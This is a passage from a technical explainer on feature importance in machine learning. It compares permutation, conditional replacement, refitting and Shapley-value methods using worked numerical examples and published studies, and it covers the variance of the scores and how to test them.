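Refitting needs no sampler and no extrapolation, because each model predicts only on rows like those it trained on. But it requires a new model for every feature, which can be impractical when one model takes days to train. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) describes a faster method that starts from the original model instead of from scratch and stops the training early. In the paper's simulations, this method stayed accurate at every level of correlation. Dropout, a shortcut that skips the retraining, overestimated importance more and more as the correlation rose.

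Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling a feature and then training a new model on the shuffled data. This keeps the number of features the same, which makes comparing the models fairer. On hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because the other features carry much of the same information. An analyst who used the first ranking to decide which features to drop might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful.

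Retraining on shuffled data can also mislead. When the target is very noisy, adding a column of pure noise sometimes improves a model, so a useful feature could appear to do harm. Hooker and colleagues therefore regard drawing conditional replacements and then training a new model on them as the gold standard. This also takes the most computation, since it requires both a sampler and a new model for each feature.

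None of these scores measures how important overlapping features are together. If two features carry the same information, conditional replacement and refitting give both scores near zero, even though dropping both would lose that information. Replacing or removing the features as a group measures their joint importance. In the three-feature example, the total index is 1.44 for water temperature, 0 for air temperature and 4 for the two together. The extra 2.56 is the part of water temperature's contribution that air temperature could have predicted.

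Replacing a group of features together also keeps the relationships within it. If the analyst copies both the air and water temperatures from another day, warm air is never paired with impossibly cold water. But someone has to choose the groups, and a group's score can't show which of its features the model uses.

Wang and colleagues found such a gap in a model of bike rentals trained on 8,645 hours of data from 2011. During the day, the score for temperature, humidity and season as a group was well above the sum of their separate scores, especially in the evening rush hour. Most of the gap came from temperature and season, each of which can largely be predicted from the other.

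### Double robustness

Estimated samplers are never perfect, but because of double robustness (see the previous section), a useless feature's score is still correct if either the model or the sampler is right. A formula in the proof by Reyero Lobo and colleagues shows why.

Let D be the difference between the model's output with a correctly drawn replacement and its output with the replacement that the imperfect sampler drew. Write m for the best predictor and f for the model, both computed on the correctly drawn row. With squared error, the expected score of a useless feature is

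E[ D² + 2(m − f)D ].

Both terms contain D. D is zero if the model ignores the feature, because the replacement makes no difference, and also if the sampler is right, because the two replacements have the same value. The score is therefore wrong only when the model uses the feature and the sampler is wrong.

Suppose some of the weight on water temperature in a model of the algae is wrongly placed on air temperature, so that f = 1.5X1 + X2 + 0.5X3. Air temperature adds nothing to the best prediction, so its score should be zero. The table gives the error increase for this model and for one with a tenth as much weight misplaced. The imperfect sampler uses a mean of 0.7 × X1 for X3 instead of 0.8 × X1.

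| Method | Weight of 0.5 on X3 | Weight of 0.05 on X3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Conditional replacement, imperfect sampler | 0.0125 | 0.000125 |
| Conditional replacement, exact sampler | 0 | 0 |
| Refitting | −0.1 | −0.001 |

Refitting gives a negative score, as it did for X4 in the previous section. Shuffling does worst because it makes the two temperatures differ far more than they do in reality, and this model's error depends on how much they differ.

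The formula also explains why conditional replacement improves so quickly with more training data for linear models, as the previous section reported. For these models, D is the product of the model's error in the feature's coefficient and the sampler's error. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so D shrinks in proportion to 1/n and D² in proportion to 1/n². The other term averages to zero if the model and the sampler train on separate data.

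Under the theorem, the sampler is enough only if the loss is continuous and bounded and the model is continuous, which excludes decision trees. The model is enough only if its reliance on useless features disappears as the training data grow. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also tested the idea on breast cancer data by adding an artificial useless feature made from the real ones. Conditional replacement gave it no importance even when it correlated strongly with the real features. These results apply only to useless features, and the score of a useful one still depends on a good sampler.

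### Should redundancy lower a score?

Suppose that X1, X2 and X3 are all 1 on some day, so the model predicts 3. Marginal replacement of the water temperature lowers the average prediction to 1, a difference of 2. Conditional replacement lowers it only to 2.6, a difference of 0.4, because warm air already implies warm water. The difference for nutrients is 1 either way. Water temperature is therefore more important than nutrients under marginal replacement but less important under conditional replacement.

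Wang and colleagues instead use the mean squared prediction change, which they split into the variance of the predictions over realistic replacements and the squared distance between the average of those predictions and the actual prediction. For water temperature on this day, the variance is 1.44 and the squared distance is 0.16, for a total of 1.6. For nutrients, both parts are 1, for a total of 2. If the water had been cold (X1 = −1) under the same warm air, the squared distance for water temperature would have been 12.96 and the total 14.4. A conditional score is thus large when a feature has a surprising value that affects the model's prediction.

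Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, object to scores that fall because features are correlated, an effect they call "correlation distortion". If growth rises by 2 for each unit of water temperature, they see no reason why also measuring air temperature should make water temperature less important. They want a score to be zero exactly when the best predictor doesn't depend on the feature, to be unaffected by the correlation between that feature and the others, and to equal the squared coefficient in a linear model.

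One of their solutions is to divide the total index by the variance left in the feature itself once we know the others:

| Quantity | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 1.44 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance left in the feature | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Rescaled index | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The rescaled index recovers the squared coefficients, but it depends on units, as a gradient does, so the features need a common scale first. It also magnifies estimation errors when features are strongly correlated, because it divides by a small number. At a correlation of 0.99, any error in the estimated total index becomes about 50 times larger.

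At a correlation of 1, the index is zero divided by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman defend this in *Feature Importance* (2023) because no data can separate the effects of two features that always move together, so an infinitely wide confidence interval represents what is known better than a score of zero. The paper also defines a version of refitting importance that gives the score a feature would have if it were independent of the others. For the three-feature example, this again gives 4, 1 and 0.

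Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that people sometimes want redundant features to score lower. The number of rooms in a house largely follows from its floor area, so someone looking for measurements that each add unique information about prices would reasonably score both lower than the neighbourhood.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement for a different reason. They rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. Seeing that the water is warm is evidence that the air is warm too. But typing a higher water temperature into the model doesn't change the number in the air temperature column. Since an explanation of a model is about what its inputs do to its output, they argue, the right way to drop a feature is to average over its marginal distribution. SHAP, a popular program for Shapley values,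 had justified itself with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the justification wrong, so later attempts to make SHAP more faithful to the conditional version made it worse. (Conditional Shapley values can even give a share to air temperature, which the model ignores.)

This argument is convincing for learning what a particular model computes. It is less useful for claims about the estuary, because the intervention changes a column of data, not the water. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally unimportant if setting it to any value in the real world would leave the distribution of the target unchanged. If warm air heats the water, air temperature affects the algae, even though marginal replacement, conditional replacement and refitting all give it a score of zero. Marginal replacement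 also brings back extrapolation whenever a model has learned from data, which the causal argument doesn't fix.

### What a permutation score of zero means

Researchers also disagree about what a permutation score reveals about the data. A feature can be associated with the target on its own or given the other features. For example, air temperature has a correlation of 0.65 with algal growth, but no association with it given the other features.

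According to Ewald and colleagues, permutation importance can reveal the first kind of association, but only under strong assumptions. A nonzero score shows that a feature is associated with the target only if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same target value. A score of zero shows no association only if, in addition, the feature is independent of the others overall and the model is the best possible one for cross-entropy loss. They argue that no score can reveal both kinds of association, and conclude that permutation importance is unsuitable for the second.

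Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by proving that a score of zero means the feature adds nothing to the others. Besides the best predictor and independent noise mentioned in the previous section, they assume that no feature is an exact function of the rest. They have a similar condition for classification. A well-trained model doesn't use features that add nothing, so shuffling them has no effect.

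They also point out that Ewald and colleagues' assumptions are strong enough to settle both questions. If a feature is independent of the target, and also independent of the other features among cases with the same target value, then it is jointly independent of the target and the other features. It therefore can't help predict the target when the others are known.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues have the better argument about what a score of zero means. The ideal model gives air temperature a permutation score of zero despite the correlation of 0.65, so zero can't mean that there is no association. An experiment by Ewald and colleagues also supports this. Their target was x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus noise, and x4 was a noisy copy of x3. Shuffling identified x4 and x5 as important but not x3, which Ewald and colleagues count as a failure because x3 is associated with the target. But x3 adds nothing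 once x4 is known, so zero is the right score if the question is whether a feature adds information to the others.

Nonzero scores are harder to interpret, because no fitted model is the best predictor. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that a model's reliance on useless features disappears with enough data, and in their simulation with 50 correlated features, shuffling gave the useless ones no importance. But Hooker and Mentch's forests, trained on 200 observations, relied on a useless feature with a correlation of 0.9, and the forest in *xplainfi* gave air temperature a score of 0.152. A small permutation score for a feature that correlates with an important one is therefore weak evidence that it adds anything. A nonzero conditional score is better evidence because, according to Ewald and colleagues' analysis, it shows that the feature adds information about the target even if the model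 is poor, as long as the replacement values come from the right distribution.

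## How removing one feature relates to Shapley values

Most of the scores so far measure what happens when a model loses one feature and keeps all the others. Shapley values also count what a feature contributes when some or all of the others are missing. The single-removal score is one of the terms in the Shapley formula. Shapley values usually take far more computation.

### The formula and its axioms

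Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and a value function v(S) gives the worth of any subset S of them. To explain one prediction, analysts usually take v(S) to be the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

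φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the rise in value when j joins the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all d! possible orders in which the features in S come first, then j, then the rest.

Take the day in the three-feature example when X1, X2 and X3 are all 1 and the model predicts 3. With conditional replacement, the terms for the water temperature X1 are:

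| Features already known | Weight | Expected prediction without X1 | With X1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nutrients | 1/6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Air temperature | 1/6 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Nutrients and air temperature | 1/3 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.4 |

The weighted average of the rises is 1.2. The same calculation gives 1 for nutrients and 0.8 for air temperature.

The last row is the conditional single-removal score of 0.4 from the previous section. Blücher and colleagues point out that, in general, the prediction change from removing feature j is the term of the Shapley value in which S contains all the other features. This term has a weight of 1/d.

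Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of all the features together minus the value of none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

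Single removal satisfies the last three, because its score is just one difference between two values of v. However, linearity in the model's output fails for classifiers if the analyst compares log probabilities. Single removal doesn't satisfy efficiency. For example, on the day in the table, the Shapley values add up to 3, which is the prediction minus the average prediction of 0, while the single-removal scores of 0.4, 1 and 0 add up to 1.4.

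The two methods agree if the model is additive and the features are independent. A feature then adds the same amount whatever else is known, so every term in the sum is equal. For a linear model, this amount is the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean. With marginal replacement, the model only has to be additive, because the replacement values are drawn without regard to correlations. Both methods then give 2, 1 and 0 on this day.

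### Two bits joined by "or"

Interactions between features also make the methods give different scores, even if the features are independent. Let X and Y be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let f = X or Y, which is 1 unless both bits are 0. The average output is 0.75. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. If we remove either bit, the expected output is still 1 because the remaining bit is enough, so both single-removal scores are zero.

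X and Y each have a Shapley value of 0.125. X raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 in the half of the orders where it comes first, and adds nothing in the half where it comes second. The same is true of Y.

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used this example to object to single removal, which seems to imply that neither bit is relevant, although the two together determine the output. The problem could easily arise in practice. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, each would score zero for a patient who has both.

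Blücher and colleagues reply that the two zeros are correct but incomplete. They add an interaction term, which is the change from removing both features minus the changes from removing each one alone. At (1, 1), removing both bits lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.75, so the interaction is 0.25 − 0 − 0 = 0.25. The first three scores in each row of this table add up to the total:

| Input | Remove X | Remove Y | Interaction | Total | Shapley value of X | Shapley value of Y |
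|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With two independent features, each Shapley value equals the feature's single-removal score plus half the interaction. Combining them into one number loses information. The "or" model and the additive model 0.5 + 0.25X + 0.25Y both have an output of 1 at (1, 1), an average output of 0.75 and Shapley values of 0.125. But removing one bit lowers the additive model's output by 0.125 and leaves the "or" model's output unchanged. Someone deciding whether a patient can skip one of two tests would need to know which of these models they had.

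The reply is convincing for two features. With more features there can be many interactions, and the decomposition stays short only if the analyst picks a few pairs or groups to examine. To make the parts add up, Blücher and colleagues also draw a replacement for Y without using the value of its partner X, so when the two are correlated, the individual terms do not exactly equal the ordinary conditional scores.

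The interaction term is also hard to interpret by itself. Blücher and colleagues show that "or", "and" and "exclusive or" (true when exactly one bit is 1) have the same interaction terms up to a constant factor, which relative to "or" is −1 for "and" and 2 for "exclusive or". An analyst who knew only that X and Y interact could not tell which of the three functions was involved.

Shapley values can also miss features. Suppose a model takes two fair bits, X and Y, and returns 3 if both are 0, 1 if both are 1, and 0 if they differ. Its average output is 1. At (1, 1), learning X first lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5, and learning it second raises the output from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so X has a Shapley value of zero, as does Y by symmetry. Removing only one bit gives that bit a score of 0.5. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley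 values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction and nonzero for features that are irrelevant to it.

### Dividing up the explained variance

For a global score, the value function can be the variance that a subset of features explains, which is the variance of the best prediction from those features alone. In the three-feature example, water temperature alone explains 4, nutrients explain 1 and air temperature explains 2.56. All three explain 5, because air temperature adds nothing once water temperature is known.

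The Shapley values then depend only on which temperature comes first. If it is the water temperature, it gets 4 and the air temperature gets 0. If it is the air temperature, it gets 2.56 and the water temperature gets the remaining 1.44. Each happens in half of the orders, so the averages are 2.72 and 1.28:

| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 4 | 1 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
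| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 2.72 | 1 | 1.28 | 5 |
| Total index | 1.44 | 1 | 0 | 2.44 |
| Shapley value, marginal replacement | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Air temperature gets a higher conditional Shapley value than nutrients, although the model uses nutrients and not air temperature. Marginal replacement removes this credit because knowing X3 then gives no information about X1.

With this value function, each term in the Shapley formula is a refitting score, the accuracy lost when a model that uses only some of the features is refitted without one of them. The Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of refitting scores over 2^(d−1) smaller models, as *Feature Importance* and *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) both note. The total index uses only the largest of these models.

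SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), introduced by Covert, Lundberg and Lee in 2020, is the best-known method of this kind. Its value function is the drop in average loss when the model makes predictions from the features in S instead of always predicting the average. With squared loss and the best predictor, this is the explained variance. Training a model for every subset would take too long, so SAGE averages one model's predictions over replacement values for the missing features. In theory these values come from the conditional distribution, but SAGE usually draws them from the marginal distribution because it is easier. Reyero Lobo and colleagues stress that the two versions estimate different quantities. In the three-feature example, the scores would be 2.72, 1 and 1.28 with the conditional distribution, and about 4, 1 and 0 with the marginal distribution that the software usually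 uses.

SAGE also works with log loss, for which v(S) is the information that the features in S give about the class. In the earlier example of a disease with two symptoms, either symptom alone gives 0.28 bits, and both together give 0.46 bits. Each symptom's Shapley value is 0.23 bits, half the total, while refitting without one symptom loses 0.18 bits.

If the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value for explained variance always lies between the variance of its main effect and its total index. This follows from a theorem in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025). The main effect leaves out every interaction, the total index counts the variance of each one in full, and the Shapley value divides it equally among the features involved. One of the models that Fumagalli and colleagues use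 as an illustration is

f = X1 + X2 + X3 + X1X2 + X1X2X3,

with independent standard normal features. Each of its five terms has variance 1, so the scores are easy to work out:

| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Total index | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

For X1, the Shapley value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. Only the Shapley values add up to the output variance of 5.

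When features are correlated, the order can reverse. In the three-feature example, water temperature explains 4 on its own, but its Shapley value is 2.72 and its total index is 1.44. The total index is the smallest because air temperature duplicates much of what water temperature would add. An analyst therefore needs to check that the features are independent before treating the total index as an upper limit on the Shapley value.

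### Do the axioms justify the scores?

Many papers justify Shapley values by citing the four axioms and the proof that no other formula satisfies them. Shapley values also add up to the total, which is useful when someone has to account for a whole prediction, such as the gap between one applicant's credit score and the average. Sharing credit also avoids a weakness of removing single features. Two identical thermometers each score zero when the analyst removes them one at a time, while the symmetry axiom gives them equal, positive scores.

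But the axioms apply to a value function that someone has to choose first. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that several commonly used value functions can give very different scores. They argue that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless as a reason to prefer any particular method. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to v, which many readers take to mean a feature the model doesn't use. With conditional replacement, a feature the model doesn't use can still add to v, which is how air temperature gets its 1.28. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods.

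Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features in 442 patients. The model used only three features, but conditional Shapley values credited the other seven too. They computed each conditional expectation as an average over the training patients who share the known values. If a patient's blood pressure is unique in the data, knowing it leaves only that patient's own row, so blood pressure gets all the credit in any order where it comes first. If every value is unique, all the features get identical scores, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result.

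Their alternative is Baseline Shapley, which sets missing features to the values of one reference input. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model itself. But they also prove that integrated gradients, which averages slopes between the reference input and the actual one, is the only method that satisfies a slightly different list. For the model (X1 + X2)³ at the input (5, 1), with a reference input of zero, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to 216. The proofs give an analyst no reason to choose either pair unless the analyst can say which list of axioms is better.

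Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. Without it, an analyst could satisfy the other three axioms by dividing the total equally among all features that aren't dummies. Linearity rules out this equal division for linear models, which it would explain poorly. But when a model multiplies independent features with mean zero, the Shapley values still divide the total equally. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets a third of it, although the first value is a hundred times the last.

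Blücher and colleagues don't consider equal scores a mistake here. The product needs all three features, and no simple rule can determine how much of it belongs to each. Single removal also gives the features equal scores, but it credits each with the whole product, so the scores add up to 3. Equal scores seem reasonable for measuring how much of the output would disappear without a feature, but they are much less helpful for finding which of the three values is unusual.

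Kumar and colleagues also show that the scores depend on what the analyst counts as a feature. Suppose we add a second air thermometer to the three-feature example, an exact copy of the first that the model also ignores. The Shapley value of water temperature falls from 2.72 to 2.29, because it now comes before both air thermometers in only a third of the orders. The air thermometers get 0.85 each, or 1.71 together, up from 1.28. With more and more copies, the value for water temperature would approach its total index of 1.44. The predictions never change. The single-removal scores stay at 1.44, 1 and 0, with 0 for the new thermometer. (They would not be so stable if we copied a feature that the model needs.)

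As a remedy, Christopher Frye and colleagues propose giving up symmetry and averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If air temperature drives water temperature, air always comes first, and the scores become 1.44 for water, 1 for nutrients and 2.56 for air. If water temperature drives air temperature, they are 4, 1 and 0. This gives the analyst's causal knowledge a clear role, but Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' strong sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation.

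In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman object to using the Shapley value to measure importance in the data. It averages over smaller models, most of which predict badly, and they see no reason to care how a feature performs in those. They also don't see why importance should add up when features interact. Finally, they question what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, whereas a refitting score has a plain meaning, the accuracy lost without the feature.

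One answer to the last objection is that the Shapley value is the expected gain from adding a feature when a random number of the others is already available, with every number from none to all equally likely. For an estuary whose instruments often fail, that might be a sensible measure of how useful an air thermometer is as a backup. But few people who compute Shapley values have such a situation in mind, and even then, the instruments are unlikely to fail with exactly these probabilities.

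Sharing credit among features doesn't remove the effects of correlation either. Suppose ten features are exact copies of one another, each with variance 1, and the target equals one of them. Each feature then has a Shapley value of only 0.1. If the target is instead the sum of nine of them, its variance is 81 and each feature gets 8.1, including the tenth, which isn't in the sum. (The formula printed in *Feature Importance* gives 100 for this case, which is more than the total variance.) Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated than refitting scores, take much more computation, and offer little added benefit. They recommend the rescaled refitting score described in the previous section.

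Other researchers keep the averaging but change the weights. WeightedSHAP, which Yongchan Kwon and James Zou introduced in 2022, drops the efficiency axiom and uses the data to set the weight for each subset size. Putting all the weight on the largest subsets gives the single-removal score.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues apply their own minimum requirement, that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others. Conditional SAGE violates this requirement. Marginal SAGE and the total index meet it under the assumptions about noise in the target described earlier. On simulated data with ten correlated features and 5,000 rows, every method that meets the requirement in theory scored a useless feature at about zero, while conditional SAGE gave it clear importance. The result was the same when the researchers added a useless feature, correlated with the real ones, to a bike rental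 dataset.

This is good evidence against using conditional Shapley values to decide which variables to keep. They may still be suitable for dividing a total among features, where giving some credit to a correlated feature may be intended. The four axioms are a sound reason to use Shapley values for that purpose, once the analyst has chosen a value function and has a reason to want the scores to add up, but they give little reason to treat the scores as a general measure of feature importance.

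### What the extra terms cost

Scoring d features by single removal requires d + 1 values of v, one with every feature known and one for each feature removed, while exact Shapley values generally require all 2^d. Computing each value may require averaging over hundreds of replacement draws or training a new model.

Programs therefore estimate Shapley values by sampling. One method is to draw a random order, add the features one at a time, record the rise in v from each, and average each feature's contributions over many orders. Each order requires d + 1 values of v and gives one contribution per feature. For water temperature in the three-feature example, the contribution is 4 or 1.44 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1.28. An average over 100 orders would typically be off by about 0.13, and reducing that to 0.013 would take 10,000 orders.

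KernelSHAP uses regression instead. It looks for one number per feature such that the numbers for the features in S add up to v(S), measured from the value with no features known, as closely as possible across subsets. The Shapley values are the solution if the squared error for each subset has the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size, and if the scores for all the features together add up to the exact total. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Verdinelli and Wasserman call these weights non-intuitive, but they do show another way to read the Shapley values, as an additive approximation to a value function that may not be additive at all.

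Sampling helps less when every value requires refitting the model. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result by Brian Williamson and Jean Feng that the number of sampled models must grow in proportion to the number of rows for the estimates to be accurate. A large dataset could therefore require training thousands of models. Much faster exact algorithms exist for decision trees and forests, but they rely on assumptions about how the features are distributed.

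Single removal also lets the analyst score only the features of interest. Blücher and colleagues point out that efficiency ties all the Shapley values together, so a program has to handle every feature or sample many subsets even to score one. Computing the interaction between two chosen features takes only four values of v, so it is practical to score every feature by single removal and then test for interactions among the highest-ranked ones, although this would miss both bits in the "or" example at (1, 1).

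### A common account

Fumagalli and colleagues fit single-removal scores and Shapley values into one framework. They split the value function into a separate contribution m(S) from each subset of features, so that the value of any set T is the sum of the contributions of all the subsets inside it:

v(T) = Σ m(S), summed over every S contained in T.

The contribution of a single feature is the rise in value when it is the only one known. The contribution of a pair is whatever the two features add together beyond their separate contributions, and larger groups follow the same pattern. For a single prediction, these contributions are the functional ANOVA terms evaluated at that input. A score for feature j can then include interactions to three different degrees:

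| Effect | Sum over subsets containing j | Other features known |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | m(j) only | None |
| Partial (the Shapley value) | m(S) / \|S\| | An average over all subsets |
| Full (single removal) | m(S) | All |

In the "or" example at (1, 1), each bit alone contributes 0.25 and the pair contributes −0.25, because the second bit adds nothing to the first. The pure, partial and full effects of each bit are therefore 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The same pattern appears in the explained variance of the three-feature example, where water temperature contributes 4, air temperature contributes 2.56, and the pair contributes −2.56 because the two share that much information. Adding none, half or all of this negative term gives 4, 2.72 and 1.44 for water temperature, and 2.56, 1.28 and 0 for air temperature. Redundancy between features and interaction inside the model affect the scores in the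 same way, so an analyst can't tell from a conditional score alone which of the two is responsible.

The framework's other two main choices, what to explain and how to replace missing features, are much like those of Covert and colleagues. In the framework's terms, permutation importance measures a full effect and SAGE measures a partial one. Breiman's forest trained on vote 4 alone came close to measuring a pure effect.

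Comparing a feature's pure, partial and full effects can show where a model relies on interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a model on California house prices and found that median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a large full effect, mostly because it interacted with latitude and longitude. They also examined a language model that rates how positive a text is, using the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive, probably because the word turns the complaint about the acting into a concession.

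Comparing the pure and full effects of every feature takes little computation, because it needs only 2d + 2 values of v for d features, or 42 for 20 features. A large gap between a feature's two effects is clear evidence of interaction or redundancy. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that both are absent, because contributions can cancel. In the model X1X2 − X1X2X3, with independent features that average zero, the pure and full effects of X1 are both zero when all three features equal 1. Its Shapley value is 1/6, because adding X1 changes v when X2 is known and X3 is not.

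## Repeating the measurement and testing it

An importance score changes if the analyst draws new noise, collects new rows of data or trains the model again. The analyst needs to know how large these changes are before interpreting a small score or a small gap between two scores.

### Three sources of variation

| Source | How to observe it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise draws | Score the same model on the same rows with new noise | More draws per row, or more rows |
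| Rows of data | Score the same model on new held-out rows | More held-out rows |
| Training run | Train again, on a new sample or with new random settings | Averaging over several models, or more training data |

The three-feature example shows how the first two combine. Suppose e has variance 1 and the analyst draws replacements for the water temperature X1 from its known distribution. The change in squared error for a single row then has a variance of 160, of which 112 comes from the draw and 48 from the row. With N rows and K draws per row, the variance of the score is (48 + 112/K)/N. For 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.40 with one draw per row, 0.24 with ten and 0.22 with an unlimited number. Spending the same computation on 10,000 rows with one draw each brings it down to 0.13. (Shuffling is less precise, with standard errors of 0.47 for one shuffle of 1,000 rows and 0.39 for ten,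 because each value serves both as an original and as a replacement.)

Suppose that disturbing a feature in 1,000 held-out rows raises the error by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across rows. The standard error is 0.5/√1000 = 0.016, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.016, or −0.011 to 0.051. The model may not benefit from the feature at all, or the feature's importance may be more than twice the estimated 0.02. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, it would take about 2,400 rows to exclude zero.

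An analyst who uses several draws per row should average them within each row before computing the standard deviation. Treating ten draws for each of 1,000 rows as 10,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.13 for water temperature, about half the correct 0.24.

This interval describes a feature's importance to one trained model. Burk and colleagues distinguish this from the feature's importance to a learning algorithm, which requires training on many samples to estimate. They also distinguish it from the feature's importance in the process that generated the data, which requires both many samples and a model close to the best possible predictor.

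Scores from repeated training runs are usually not independent, because the training samples come from one dataset and overlap. An ordinary t-test assumes independence and divides the variance of the scores from J runs by J. A corrected version multiplies the variance by 1/J + n_test/n_train, where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows. Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation of 25 random splits with 90% of the rows used for training. With those settings, the correction nearly doubles the standard error.

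### One fixed permutation

When the analyst averages the scores from B random shuffles, the variance due to shuffling falls in proportion to 1/B. *One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025) eliminates this variance by using a single fixed permutation. The method sorts a feature's values and replaces each with the value half the dataset further along, wrapping around at the end, so the values 1 to 6 become 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3. Dorador proves that this permutation maximizes the smallest distance any value moves, with distance measured around the sorted list as if it were a circle. Reversing the order, by contrast, barely moves the values in the middle.

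Dorador tested the method in 192 simulated scenarios, each repeated 50 times, using linear and logistic models because their coefficients reveal the correct scores. These are the average correlations with the correct scores when the true relationship was linear:

| Method | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed permutation | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| One random shuffle | 0.900 | 0.868 |
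| Average of ten random shuffles | 0.910 | 0.882 |

In regression, the fixed permutation took about 25 milliseconds and the ten shuffles about 98. But Dorador's method measured the squared prediction change while the random shuffles measured the error increase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the permutation. Averaging ten shuffles instead of one removes 90% of the variance due to shuffling, but it raised the correlation in regression by only 0.010. Removing the last 10% could hardly add another 0.043, so most of the fixed permutation's advantage probably comes from measuring prediction change.

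The fixed permutation also estimates a different quantity, because it pairs each value with a distant one, so the replacement isn't independent of the original. For a linear model, this raises the mean squared prediction change by about a third if the feature is normally distributed (from 8 to 10.6 for water temperature), by half if it is uniform, and by 100% if it is a yes-or-no feature that is evenly split. Within each of Dorador's scenarios, all the features had the same type of distribution, so the inflation cancelled when the scores were rescaled to sum to one. In a dataset that mixes distribution types, the inflation could change the ranking.

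Using a fixed permutation makes a score exactly reproducible, which is useful in an audit, but it doesn't reduce the variation between rows or training runs.

### Averaging models before scoring

De Oña and Garrido recommended averaging the scores of many networks to deal with variation between training runs. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some methods, averaging the models' predictions and scoring the averaged model once is better.

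The overfitted model from earlier sections shows why. The target is X1 + e, and X4 is irrelevant. Suppose one training sample leads to the model X1 + 0.5X4 and another to X1 − 0.5X4. Refitting without X4 gives X4 a score of −0.25 in both cases, so averaging the scores still gives −0.25. But averaging the two models gives X1, and refitting then gives X4 the correct score of zero.

More generally, Paillard and colleagues show that with B models whose random errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the models multiplies the error in the refitting score by

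ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

apart from the error due to the limited number of test rows. In the example, ρ is −1 and B is 2, so the factor is zero. With ten models and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.55. The formula requires squared loss, and it assumes that any systematic errors of the models with and without the feature cancel.

Shuffling and conditional replacement gain much less because they run the same model before and after the disturbance, so most of the model's error cancels, as it did for X4.

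In simulations with 20 features and 100 random seeds, Paillard and colleagues found that averaging the models gave more accurate scores for refitting and SAGE. Averaging also separated relevant features from irrelevant ones more reliably. The gain was larger when the models had trained on different samples of rows than when they differed only in their random settings. For conditional replacement, the difference was negligible.

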